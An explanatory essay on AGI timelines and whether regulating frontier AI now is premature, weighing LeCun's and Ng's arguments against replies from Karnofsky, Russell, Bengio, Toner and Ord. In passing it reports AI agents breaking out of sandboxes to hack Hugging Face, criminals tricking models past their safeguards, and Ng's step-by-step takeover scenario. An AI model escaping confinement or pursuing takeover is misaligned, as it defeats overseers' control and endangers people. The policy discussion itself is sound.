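# The chance of early AGI as a reply to the claim that AI regulation is premature

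## What the dispute over timing is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Governments have to decide whether and when to place binding duties on the companies trying to build it. Opponents often say that AGI is decades away, so rules written now would be premature. Others often accept that estimate but reject the conclusion, because someone who expects AGI in twenty years may still see a real chance of it within ten, and laws, agencies and treaties take years to build.

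The dispute is active in December 2026 because leading laboratories expect very powerful systems within a few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, reports a median expert forecast of 2050.

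### Timelines, medians and the early tail

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or some similar threshold. People usually quote it as a year, but it is properly a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive, with some probability that it never does.

A hypothetical forecaster estimates the probability F(t) that AGI arrives within t years as F(5) = 0.10, F(10) = 0.25 and F(20) = 0.50. Her median is 20 years, the point by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. Her 10th percentile is 5 years, because she gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by then. Her early tail is the probability she gives to arrival well before the median, which is 25 percent if the cut-off is 10 years.

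Forecasts with the same median can give very different probabilities of early AGI. A second forecaster might think that AGI needs some invention at least fifteen years off, and so give F(10) = 0.01 and F(20) = 0.50. Both forecasters would say "about twenty years" if asked when AGI will arrive, but their probabilities of AGI within ten years, which are what matter to a legislator planning for the next decade, differ by a factor of 25.

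A period without AGI does not refute a forecast of this kind either. Suppose five years pass without AGI and the first forecaster learns nothing else. Her probability that AGI arrives in the next five years is then (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 17 percent, up from the 10 percent she gave for the first five.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive tend to rise steeply and then trail off over decades. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast as an example. Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon. His distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2027 to some point after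 2050. Ord thinks that giving a single year misleads almost everyone who hears it, because most people take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

A group's median also does not show how much its members disagree. The "median expert" is the person whose answer falls in the middle when the panel's answers are ranked, and many members' answers may be much higher or lower. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier working paper from the same institute, found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions.

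### Why the definition moves the date

Two people can give different dates for AGI because they have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers that shows this. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between two thresholds that sound close to each other.

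The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The 2050 date also assumes that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

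OpenAI's target for 2028 is a system that advances AI research under human supervision. Such a system could exist for years before AI could outperform nearly all lawyers and accountants, so OpenAI could meet its target without proving the median expert wrong. The system could also speed up the development of other AI capabilities. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an AI system that designs its own successor is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

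80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition of AGI used on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI that can do most remote office work might not meet it. It also doesn't test for long independent projects or new scientific insight, so a system might meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

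Forecasts may also refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability's first existence, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades, though software spreads much faster than wiring.

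The date that matters for regulation depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anybody can buy it, and that systems well short of AGI could pose serious risks in biology and cybersecurity. A distant date for AGI is therefore a weaker reason to wait than it first appears, because a system may be dangerous long before a machine might do every desk job.

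### What frontier regulation covers

Frontier regulation means binding duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Those duties vary enormously in weight.

The lightest rules concern transparency. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill that would make AI companies publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws. The Illinois law applies to advanced models that earn more than $500 million a year, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, and it aims to prevent catastrophes such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

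Audits are stricter, because an outsider checks what the company says about itself. Six technology companies accepted external audits in a White House accord in September 2026, but the accord is voluntary, so it isn't frontier regulation as defined above.

Under a licensing regime, a developer would need the government's permission before releasing a model. The Trump administration has ruled this out in Executive Order 14409, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Limits on training itself, the computation that produces a model, are heavier still. H.R. 10538, a bill now before the House of Representatives, would cover systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the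 required safety rules. Neither this bill nor its Senate counterpart has become law.

The count of operations appeals to legislators because outsiders can observe it more easily than a model's capabilities. But it is crude, as Sarma and colleagues note, because the amount of computation does not determine capability and a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to game it.

The objection that regulation is premature is much stronger against some of these measures than against others. A duty to report incidents makes sense whatever the chance of AGI by 2035, while a pause in training is hard to defend unless dangerous systems may be close. Some opponents of strict rules accept lighter ones. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) opposes "heavy-handed" legislation but favours light-touch regulation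 that addresses core concerns.

### The two arguments

The dispute over timing predates the current bills. In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, Toner describes the two sides before ChatGPT. People with "short" timelines said that extremely advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years away, and that preparing could take years or decades. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years, and wanted to focus on present problems such as bias and surveillance. Timelines have since shortened so much that what counts as long today is about as long as what counted as short then. Ord, writing for Forethought, gives as his example of long timelines Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

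In its bare form, the premature-regulation argument runs as follows:

1. The systems that would justify frontier regulation are far off, or nobody yet understands them well enough to write good rules for them.
2. Legislators will know more about those systems as they come closer.
3. Rules written now would impose costs in the meantime, and bad rules are hard to undo.
4. Once the danger is clearer, there will still be time to act.
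5. Therefore, frontier regulation should wait.

The early-tail reply has a different starting point:

1. Even if the median date for AGI is distant, there is a substantial probability that it will arrive within about ten years.
2. Laws, agencies, treaties and technical safeguards take years to put in place.
3. Decision-makers may get no warning that they accept early enough to leave them those years.
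4. Acting too late would cost more than acting too early, once both costs carry their probabilities.
5. Therefore, preparation should begin now.

Someone can accept the reply and still think that AGI will probably not arrive before 2050 and agree that legislators will know more later. But they deny that the knowledge will come in time for legislators to use it.

### What the reply depends on

Whether waiting is safe depends on two lengths of time. Lead time is the time from the decision to act until a rule, agency, treaty or safeguard works. Warning time is the time between a signal that decision-makers accept and the arrival of the dangerous system. Waiting for a signal is safe if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. If building a competent regulator takes five years and the signal comes two years before the system, the regulator will be three years late whether the system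 arrives in 2032 or 2052.

The early tail matters because without it legislators could safely start later, whether or not a signal had appeared. If the lead time is five years, rules that legislators start on today will work from year 5, and rules they start on in five years will work from year 10. The delay removes protection only if AGI arrives between those two dates, and the invented forecaster gives that a probability of 25 − 10 = 15 percent. Her 10 percent for the first five years is no reason to start building a slow institution, which would come too late in any case. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right.

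Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that, in those middle cases, no accepted signal would have prompted an earlier start. The probability that delay leaves people unprotected is then 10 percent. Let D be the harm that working rules would have prevented, and C the cost of having those rules five years early. Delay is the worse choice if 0.10 × D is greater than C, which means the harm must be more than ten times the cost. The second forecaster gives only 1 percent to the first ten years, and none of it to the first five, so on that forecast the harm would have to be more than about 150 times the cost. The reply therefore depends on a sizeable probability of early AGI, a long lead time for rules, the lack of a timely warning, and acting too late being worse than acting too early.

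The reply depends on the probability of early AGI being more than an admission of ignorance. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions low for robustness, because forecasters have no track record on AGI and their models are very sensitive to the inputs. Ord answers that uncertainty does not justify picking the convenient date. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't erupt.

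How early work on a measure needs to start depends on how long the measure takes to pass and enforce. A legislature that could do both within months would have little reason to start years ahead. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Even after a law passes, setting up an agency takes time, so the bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence would pause training while the new department hired staff and wrote rules.

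The two sides probably disagree most about how much warning governments will get. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are upon us, when only blunt responses will remain. The record so far offers some support for this. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks whose designers expected them to stay hard for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone of this sort changed policy dramatically. Evidence that alarms experts does not give governments time to prepare if legislators dismiss it. But some harms would be visible as they developed. Job losses that built up over several years, for example, would show in the statistics, and governments could respond as they appeared if the necessary programmes were already in place.

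The costs of acting late are more vivid, such as dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards. The costs of acting early are diffuse: compliance burdens that favour large incumbents, barriers to open-source development, and research that can't be counted because nobody pursues it. Sarma and colleagues think people tend to underweight these costs because they are diffuse. They also warn that an appeal to catastrophic risk, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution.

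## The case that regulating frontier AI now is premature

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of this case. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they were invented. He also called the debate on existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, "very premature" until someone has a design for a system that can learn as well as a cat. In a 2024 post, he wrote that it was "way too early" to regulate against that risk.

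Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made a similar comparison at a conference in March 2016. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he said, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He granted that intelligent robots might come some day.

Comparisons like these combine three claims that need different evidence: that the danger is far off, that rules written now will miss the dangerous system because nobody knows its design, and that rules impose costs now, whatever happens later. A legislator who expects AGI in 2029 could reject the first claim and still think that Congress would write the wrong rules.

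### The argument from distance

LeCun bases his view that AGI is distant on what he thinks current systems lack. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he explains that this works because the number of words is finite, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He therefore wants systems with a "world model", which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. Such a system could test plans internally and pick one that reaches its goal, which he says a pure LLM can't do.

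His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Scaling up current methods will not produce human-level AI.
2. The missing "conceptual breakthroughs" have to come from research, and a new idea can take anywhere from five to thirty years to change an industry.
3. Human-level AI, and the dangers that depend on it, are therefore a long way off.
4. Rules against those dangers can wait.

LeCun kept to this position through 2026. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that in February he called LLMs a dead end on the path to AGI and observed that no robot can yet do what a cat can. In September he responded to Amodei's call to slow frontier development by saying that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

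But LeCun's account of what LLMs can do has shifted. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that AI models were not capable of planning or "real reasoning". By February 2026 he was describing LLMs as strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports reasoning. In Seoul in October he said that AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). LeCun could still be right that human-level AI needs new ideas. But a system good at software might break into computer networks or help build its successor long before it could find its way around a kitchen as well as a cat.

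LeCun's recollections also give some reason to doubt that new ideas will arrive slowly. He told Manyika that he had long championed self-supervised learning, in which a model trains itself by predicting parts of its data, but had not expected it to succeed mainly in language. He also recalled that nearly every mobile speech recognition system was using a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing an improvement. He has left Meta to run AMI Labs, which is trying to make the breakthroughs whose absence is cited as a reason to think the danger is distant.

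In a Quora answer republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote that researchers hoped for a technological breakthrough but that none of them could predict when one would come. That gives us equally good reason to distrust a confident forecast that AGI will come by 2030 and one that it won't come by 2035.

The Mars comparison also assumes a long warning. People would have to land on Mars, settle there and multiply before the planet could become crowded, and everyone on Earth could watch. A commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") pointed out that it would be absurd to work on Martian overpopulation before several other events had happened. People disagree about whether dangerous AI would also have to pass through slow and visible stages, so the comparison can't settle that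 question.

### The argument from unknown design

The jet airliner comparison works better as an argument about design than about dates. A legislator in 1925 who knew for certain that jets would carry passengers within thirty years still couldn't have written a sensible rule about turbine blades. LeCun made the point more directly in June 2023, when he compared asking how to make advanced AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

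Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Good safety rules address the particular ways in which a particular kind of machine fails.
2. Engineers discover those failures by building and testing the machine, or something close to it.
3. Nobody yet has a design for the AI system that might threaten humanity.
4. Rules written now will therefore burden the wrong things and may leave the real danger alone.

LeCun's own research shows how this could happen. He proposes an architecture that predicts in an abstract representation of the world, leaving out details that nobody could predict, and plans by searching for actions that lead to a desired state. If the dangerous system worked like that, tests of how chatbots answer questions might reveal little about it. A threshold based on training computation, like the one in H.R. 10538, might also miss it, because LeCun wants machines that learn as efficiently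 as a 17-year-old who picks up driving in about 20 hours, and such a machine might need much less computation.

Ng objects to such thresholds even for current models. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he compares a large model to a powerful electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or a bioweapons laboratory. Ng thinks governments should regulate the device and the laboratory rather than the motor. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* summarises a Wired interview in which LeCun makes a similar argument. He sees no sense in regulating AI research and development, because industries such as pharmaceuticals already have strict rules that would cover their use of AI.

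A person can doubt that regulation fits frontier AI without believing that AGI is far off. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, worries about agents that could empty millions of bank accounts. But in an opinion article on his office's website, he warns readers not to expect Congress to "legislate these risks away". Criminals can trick a model into dropping its safeguards, and tests of models have limited reliability. He calls proposals for a federal version of California's transparency rules good first steps, but he would rather the government act "not to regulate, but to referee".

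Unlike a motor, an AI agent can do damage before anybody builds it into a product, while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although OpenAI had meant to confine them to sandboxes (sealed-off test environments). LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that the failures were "totally preventable".

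If LeCun is right about that, engineers already know how to prevent this failure, and a legislature could require decent sandboxes without knowing anything about the design of AGI. Such a rule would regulate research and development, which LeCun wants governments to leave alone. The argument that nobody yet knows how AGI will be designed is therefore much stronger against detailed technical rules for future systems than against requirements that address failures people have already seen.

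LeCun is right that nobody could have written rules for jets in 1925, but it doesn't follow that aviation regulation was premature. The United States passed its Air Commerce Act in 1926. The act provided for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, and it had no provisions for jets. By the time jet airliners arrived in the 1950s, the country had decades of practice in regulating aircraft.

### The argument from present cost

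Rules can do harm even if regulators get the date and the design right. LeCun told the Financial Times that premature regulation would entrench the big technology companies, and he accused some of them of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Much of the cost of a licence, an audit or a reporting system is the same whatever the size of the company. A company with billions in revenue can hire a compliance department, while a start-up may have to give up. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have the added problem that they can't supervise what strangers do with their work. Ng says that large companies hype fear to "pull up the ladder" behind them. LeCun argues that the internet flourished because it stayed open and decentralised, and he expects the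 same of AI.

Regulation could also delay useful applications. An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, responds to a proposed treaty banning superintelligence by arguing that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also help to develop vaccines against it, so a ban on such systems would block both uses. Ng argues that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI, and that spending it on extinction leaves less for unsafe medical products.

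American politicians have taken up the argument about cost more than any other. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Senator Ted Cruz promises an "intentionally and decisively light touch" modelled on the internet policy of the 1990s, which sought to avoid premature regulation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones. Some of these politicians still want Congress to act soon, by passing a single federal standard that overrides state laws.

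The strength of the argument depends on the rule. Elon Musk replied to Ng that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, and "not some startup in a garage", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). A legislature can write that distinction into law, as Illinois did when it limited its frontier law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ng himself wants duties that grow with the number of people a product reaches. The argument is much harder to answer when every large model needs a licence, because a developer of open models might never be able to satisfy the licensing authority. However, critics fear that powerful open models would help people commit cyberattacks or bioterrorism, according to the Financial Times.

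LeCun and Ng are sure that early rules would be expensive, but neither gives a figure in these statements. Without one, it's hard to say how small the chance of early AGI would have to be for waiting to be the better choice.

### Where the chance of early AGI matters

The early-tail reply is that the argument from distance depends on AGI being very unlikely in the years when rules would otherwise be in force, and a median of 2045 or 2050 doesn't establish this. The two forecasters in the opening section had the same median, but one put the chance of AGI within ten years at 25 percent and the other at 1 percent. Someone who wants to wait because AGI is far off has to agree with the second. Besides showing that LLMs alone won't lead to AGI, they have to show that nobody will find the missing ideas soon, and LeCun and Ng offer little evidence for that.

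This reply is much weaker against the argument that regulation is premature because the design of AGI is unknown. A 25 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2036 is no evidence that a rule written in 2026 would fit the system that arrives. The prospect of early AGI might even make bad rules more likely, if legislators hurry.

If AGI arrives within a few years, it may be a descendant of today's models, since there would be little time to develop anything else. Rules based on today's models would then fit best if AGI came early, which might strengthen the reply. LeCun would presumably disagree, because he thinks AGI can arrive early only through a breakthrough, which would make the design unfamiliar. So people who agree on the probability of early AGI may still disagree about whether rules written now would help, depending on how they think it would come about.

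People who cite the chance of early AGI don't deny that regulation would impose burdens now. They claim that these burdens are worth bearing, which requires comparing them with the harm that the rules would prevent.

### Why a small early chance may not be enough

Opponents of early rules can grant that AGI might come soon and still prefer to wait. The burdens of regulation are certain and begin at once, but the benefits depend on AGI arriving early, AGI being dangerous, and the rules being of a kind that would help. Researchers are learning quickly, so a rule written in three years should be better, which gives waiting what economists call option value.

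In the opening section's illustration, where the rules were assumed to work, delay was the worse choice if the harm was more than ten times the cost. If a rule written today has only a one in five chance of fitting the system that arrives, the harm has to be more than fifty times the cost for delay to be the worse choice.

Ng goes further and argues that the catastrophe itself is extremely improbable. He asks people to list the steps that would lead to it, estimate a probability for each and multiply. For extinction through an AI takeover in the next hundred years, he gives less than a 0.1 percent chance that a leading system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than a 1 percent chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than a 1 percent chance that that system gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these give a probability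 of less than one in ten million. Ng also cites behavioural economics research that found people tend to overweight very small probabilities.

Ng presents the calculation as a hypothetical illustration, but its result depends heavily on the probabilities he chose. If each step had a 10 percent chance, the result would be one in a thousand, ten thousand times higher. The later probabilities should also assume that the earlier steps have happened. If several companies train their systems in similar ways, the flaw that made one system dangerous may also have affected the others, making them less likely to stop it. Ng supports his first estimate by saying that today's advanced systems already know they should obey laws and avoid harm. The attack on Hugging Face casts doubt on that claim, even if LeCun is right that the agents were doing exactly what their developers had asked.

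Ng's number also measures something different from the early tail. His estimate is the probability of extinction, while the tail is the probability that AGI arrives early. The tail is 25 percent, well above the range in which people mistake tiny chances for larger ones. Someone could coherently accept both estimates, but they would then oppose strict rules because they think AGI will be safe whenever it comes, which is not a reason to call regulation premature.

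The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on people learning what they need to know in time. LeCun said in Seoul that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Ng suggests that a wave of new cures would be a warning sign for biological weapons, because AI will probably let well-funded pharmaceutical companies create many cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a terrorist group with few resources build a weapon. People could check for this sign, but it is useful only if the cures come well before the weapons, and Ng doesn't estimate how long the gap would be.

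Recent events give the optimists some support by showing that a demonstration can persuade sceptical officials. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI then changed their statements and actions remarkably. But they did so only once the model existed, which is late if the rules needed to govern such a model take years to build.

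Ng still wants governments to act in the meantime. He asks Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to hire AI engineers and estimate the probability of each catastrophe, and to make large platforms disclose more about their effects. The Persuasion essay, though scornful of "doomers", would prioritize developing independent expertise to "monitor, test, and approve" the more powerful systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whom Ng cites, have developed a fuller policy from similar views. An agency that could test and approve powerful models would take years to staff, so even people who think binding rules are premature have some reason to start building one early.

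## The reply from the chance of early arrival

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) quoted Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars and explained why he thought very powerful AI might be much closer than Ng did. Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2036 at 10 percent or more. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which might happen even if the AI can't match people at everything.

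### A one-in-ten chance by 2036

Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield an estimate of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1 percent. He put little weight on surveys of AI researchers. Most respondents had probably answered off the cuff, and people who agree to take such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

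Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three friends, the young researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With a few colleagues, they listed the important kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list wasn't obviously long, many of the problems on it might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. He concluded that deep learning plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality might be enough.

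Karnofsky acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of this because most of the conversations were never written down. His advisers were also not a representative sample. Amodei now runs Anthropic and is among the best-known people who expect very powerful AI soon, so his opinions in 2016 and today are hardly independent evidence.

Karnofsky does address the suspicion that his 10 percent estimate merely expresses ignorance. He rejects arguments known as Pascal's Mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm is supposed to outweigh everything else. He says that being unable to prove that a probability is very low doesn't make it reasonably high. His investigation could have lowered his estimate, for example if the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied. He also gave much lower probabilities to other claims that might sound about as likely. He thought there was at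 most a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

Karnofsky used his estimate to decide where to give money. Coefficient Giving's companion post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents the cause as an outstanding philanthropic opportunity. A legislature needs a better reason to act on a 10 percent chance than a foundation does, because a licensing law binds even people who think the chance is 1 percent, whereas a foundation spending its own money imposes little on them.

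### When preparation has to start

Later in 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts thought AI threatened humanity.

One of those experts was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had chosen "more than 25 years" and thought the threat was serious. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell point out that Etzioni had asked only about dates. By his logic, they say, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They add that one can warn about a long-term risk without claiming it is imminent, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had expressly denied claiming this in *Superintelligence*, the book Etzioni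 was attacking. In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom but did not address the comparison with climate change.

The comparison with climate change shows that a distant harm can call for early action, but it doesn't show that AI is such a case. Emissions today add to warming later, so every year of delay makes the problem worse. A year's delay in writing AI rules may do no harm if the rules are still ready in time.

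When to start preparing for a danger depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. Russell made this point in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, by imagining that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Russell says nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work on a solution. If a deflector took 20 years to build, engineers would have to start by 2049. But nobody could say in advance how long it would take, so Russell expects the world would begin at once.

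The asteroid argument works even if there is no chance of early arrival, since everyone knows that the asteroid is fifty years away. It is therefore a good answer to the bare claim that AGI is too distant to think about, but a weaker answer to LeCun's complaint that nobody knows the design of the dangerous system, because astronomers could measure an asteroid and engineers would know what they had to deflect. Russell thinks he does know what needs fixing in AI, which is that researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective that people can't specify completely and correctly. His remedy is to rebuild the field on a different basis, which is a research programme rather than a law.

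Russell also thinks Ng's comparison with Mars is misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and has often debated him, applied the argument to regulation in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He was answering people who say there is no need to regulate against AGI's risks because it doesn't exist yet and nobody can know what it will look like. His main answer is that nobody knows when AGI will emerge, while legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take "many years, if not decades" to put in place. He adds that some trick on top of current methods might be enough to produce AGI.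 Before ChatGPT came out, he and most other AI researchers thought its abilities were decades away.

Bengio also asks who could honestly say that advances are "certainly not around the corner". Hardly anyone could, but by Karnofsky's standard, being unable to rule out early AGI doesn't make it probable enough to legislate for. Bengio's stronger evidence is the trend in capabilities and the fact that experts had recently been wrong by decades. An error that large is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AGI is far off, and some reason to distrust confident predictions that it is near. Bengio accepts this, and says that progress might continue at the same rate or stall for decades.

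On the problem of unknown design, Bengio agrees with the critics that rigid rules would not work well for a technology that changes so quickly. He favours laws that state principles and let the regulator adapt as new risks appear, and cites the Federal Aviation Administration as an example. Such laws would help with unfamiliar systems, but a regulator might use its broad discretion badly, which is part of what opponents of early regulation fear.

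### What "long" timelines now mean

To show how far opinion has moved, Helen Toner (2025) notes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that defending a claim like Karnofsky's took an 8,500-word post in 2016. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines wanted more safety research, international agreement on which systems were too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies to stop adversaries from stealing their models. Their opponents thought the effort would be wasted. Toner considers this a perfectly sensible disagreement.

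Many of today's sceptics say that human-level AI is 10 or 20 years away, which was the alarming estimate in the old debate. Toner says that human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". The two sides used to agree, more or less, that AI arriving that soon would be a reason to prepare, but disagreed about whether it would. A sceptic who now accepts the estimate but still thinks preparation is premature needs a reason other than the distance to AGI. Preparation may take less time than people used to think, or the proposed measures may do more harm than good.

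This argument doesn't depend on an unlikely early arrival either, because it accepts the sceptic's own central estimate and holds that 10 or 20 years may not be long. But it works only on people whose estimates have already come down that far. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel says 2050, which is 24 years away, and others think AGI is more distant. A commenter on Toner's essay doubted that opinion had moved much outside technology circles. Two months earlier, the commenter wrote, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed. The physicists may have known little about recent AI, though the commenter thinks that people in technology may be equally ignorant of physics.

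Toner mostly recommends measures that build knowledge and expertise. She wants governments with more technical skill, independent organisations that can verify companies' claims, and investment in the science of measuring, understanding and controlling AI systems. Someone could support all of these measures and still oppose H.R. 10538.

### Planning without a date

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) contains the fullest version of the reply. Ord thinks most people should spread their probability for AGI's arrival over a wide range of years, rather than have short or long timelines, because the experts disagree and nobody is in a good position to say which is right.

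Ord gives two reasons against being sure that AGI will arrive in a narrow range of years. The first is that anyone this sure has to believe that very few of the equally well-informed people who disagree could be seeing things more clearly. Ord thinks this is overconfident, since between equals the other person sees more clearly about half the time. Those who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all of their evidence. The second reason is that many experts are very uncertain themselves. Even forecasters with very different medians, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, give probability to many of the same years.

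Of the two invented forecasters from the opening section, the first gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving within ten years and the second gave it 1 percent. A legislator who can't tell which of them is better informed might take the average, which is 13 percent. If she thinks the second is three times as likely to be right, her probability should be (0.25 × 25) + (0.75 × 1), or 7 percent. To reach 1 percent, she would have to be sure that the first forecaster is wrong.

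This argument's weakness is that it assumes the experts are equals. LeCun might say that people who expect AGI soon misunderstand what language models lack, so they don't deserve equal weight. Ord's argument can't settle that, and it doesn't determine how much weight each expert should get. But it does show that a legislator has to trust LeCun almost completely before she can ignore the other experts.

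Ord warns against two mistakes that he considers common in policy. One is to choose a convenient date for AGI because the real date is uncertain. A government minister who hears that AGI might come in three years or in thirty may decide to plan for thirty, since the experts agree that this is credible. Ord's mayor makes the same mistake when he ignores a 20 percent chance of an eruption, and he is neglecting his job even though the volcano will probably not erupt.

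The volcano example shows that an improbable outcome can still deserve a plan, but it is less helpful for choosing the plan. A 20 percent chance of an eruption is a much stronger reason to mark evacuation routes than to empty the town. Volcanologists can also study past eruptions, whereas there are no past AGIs from which to calculate a frequency.

The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which Ord doubts will happen in time. He thinks waiting amounts to choosing one of the bluntest and least effective options, though it might feel neutral to an official who can't decide between the forecasts.

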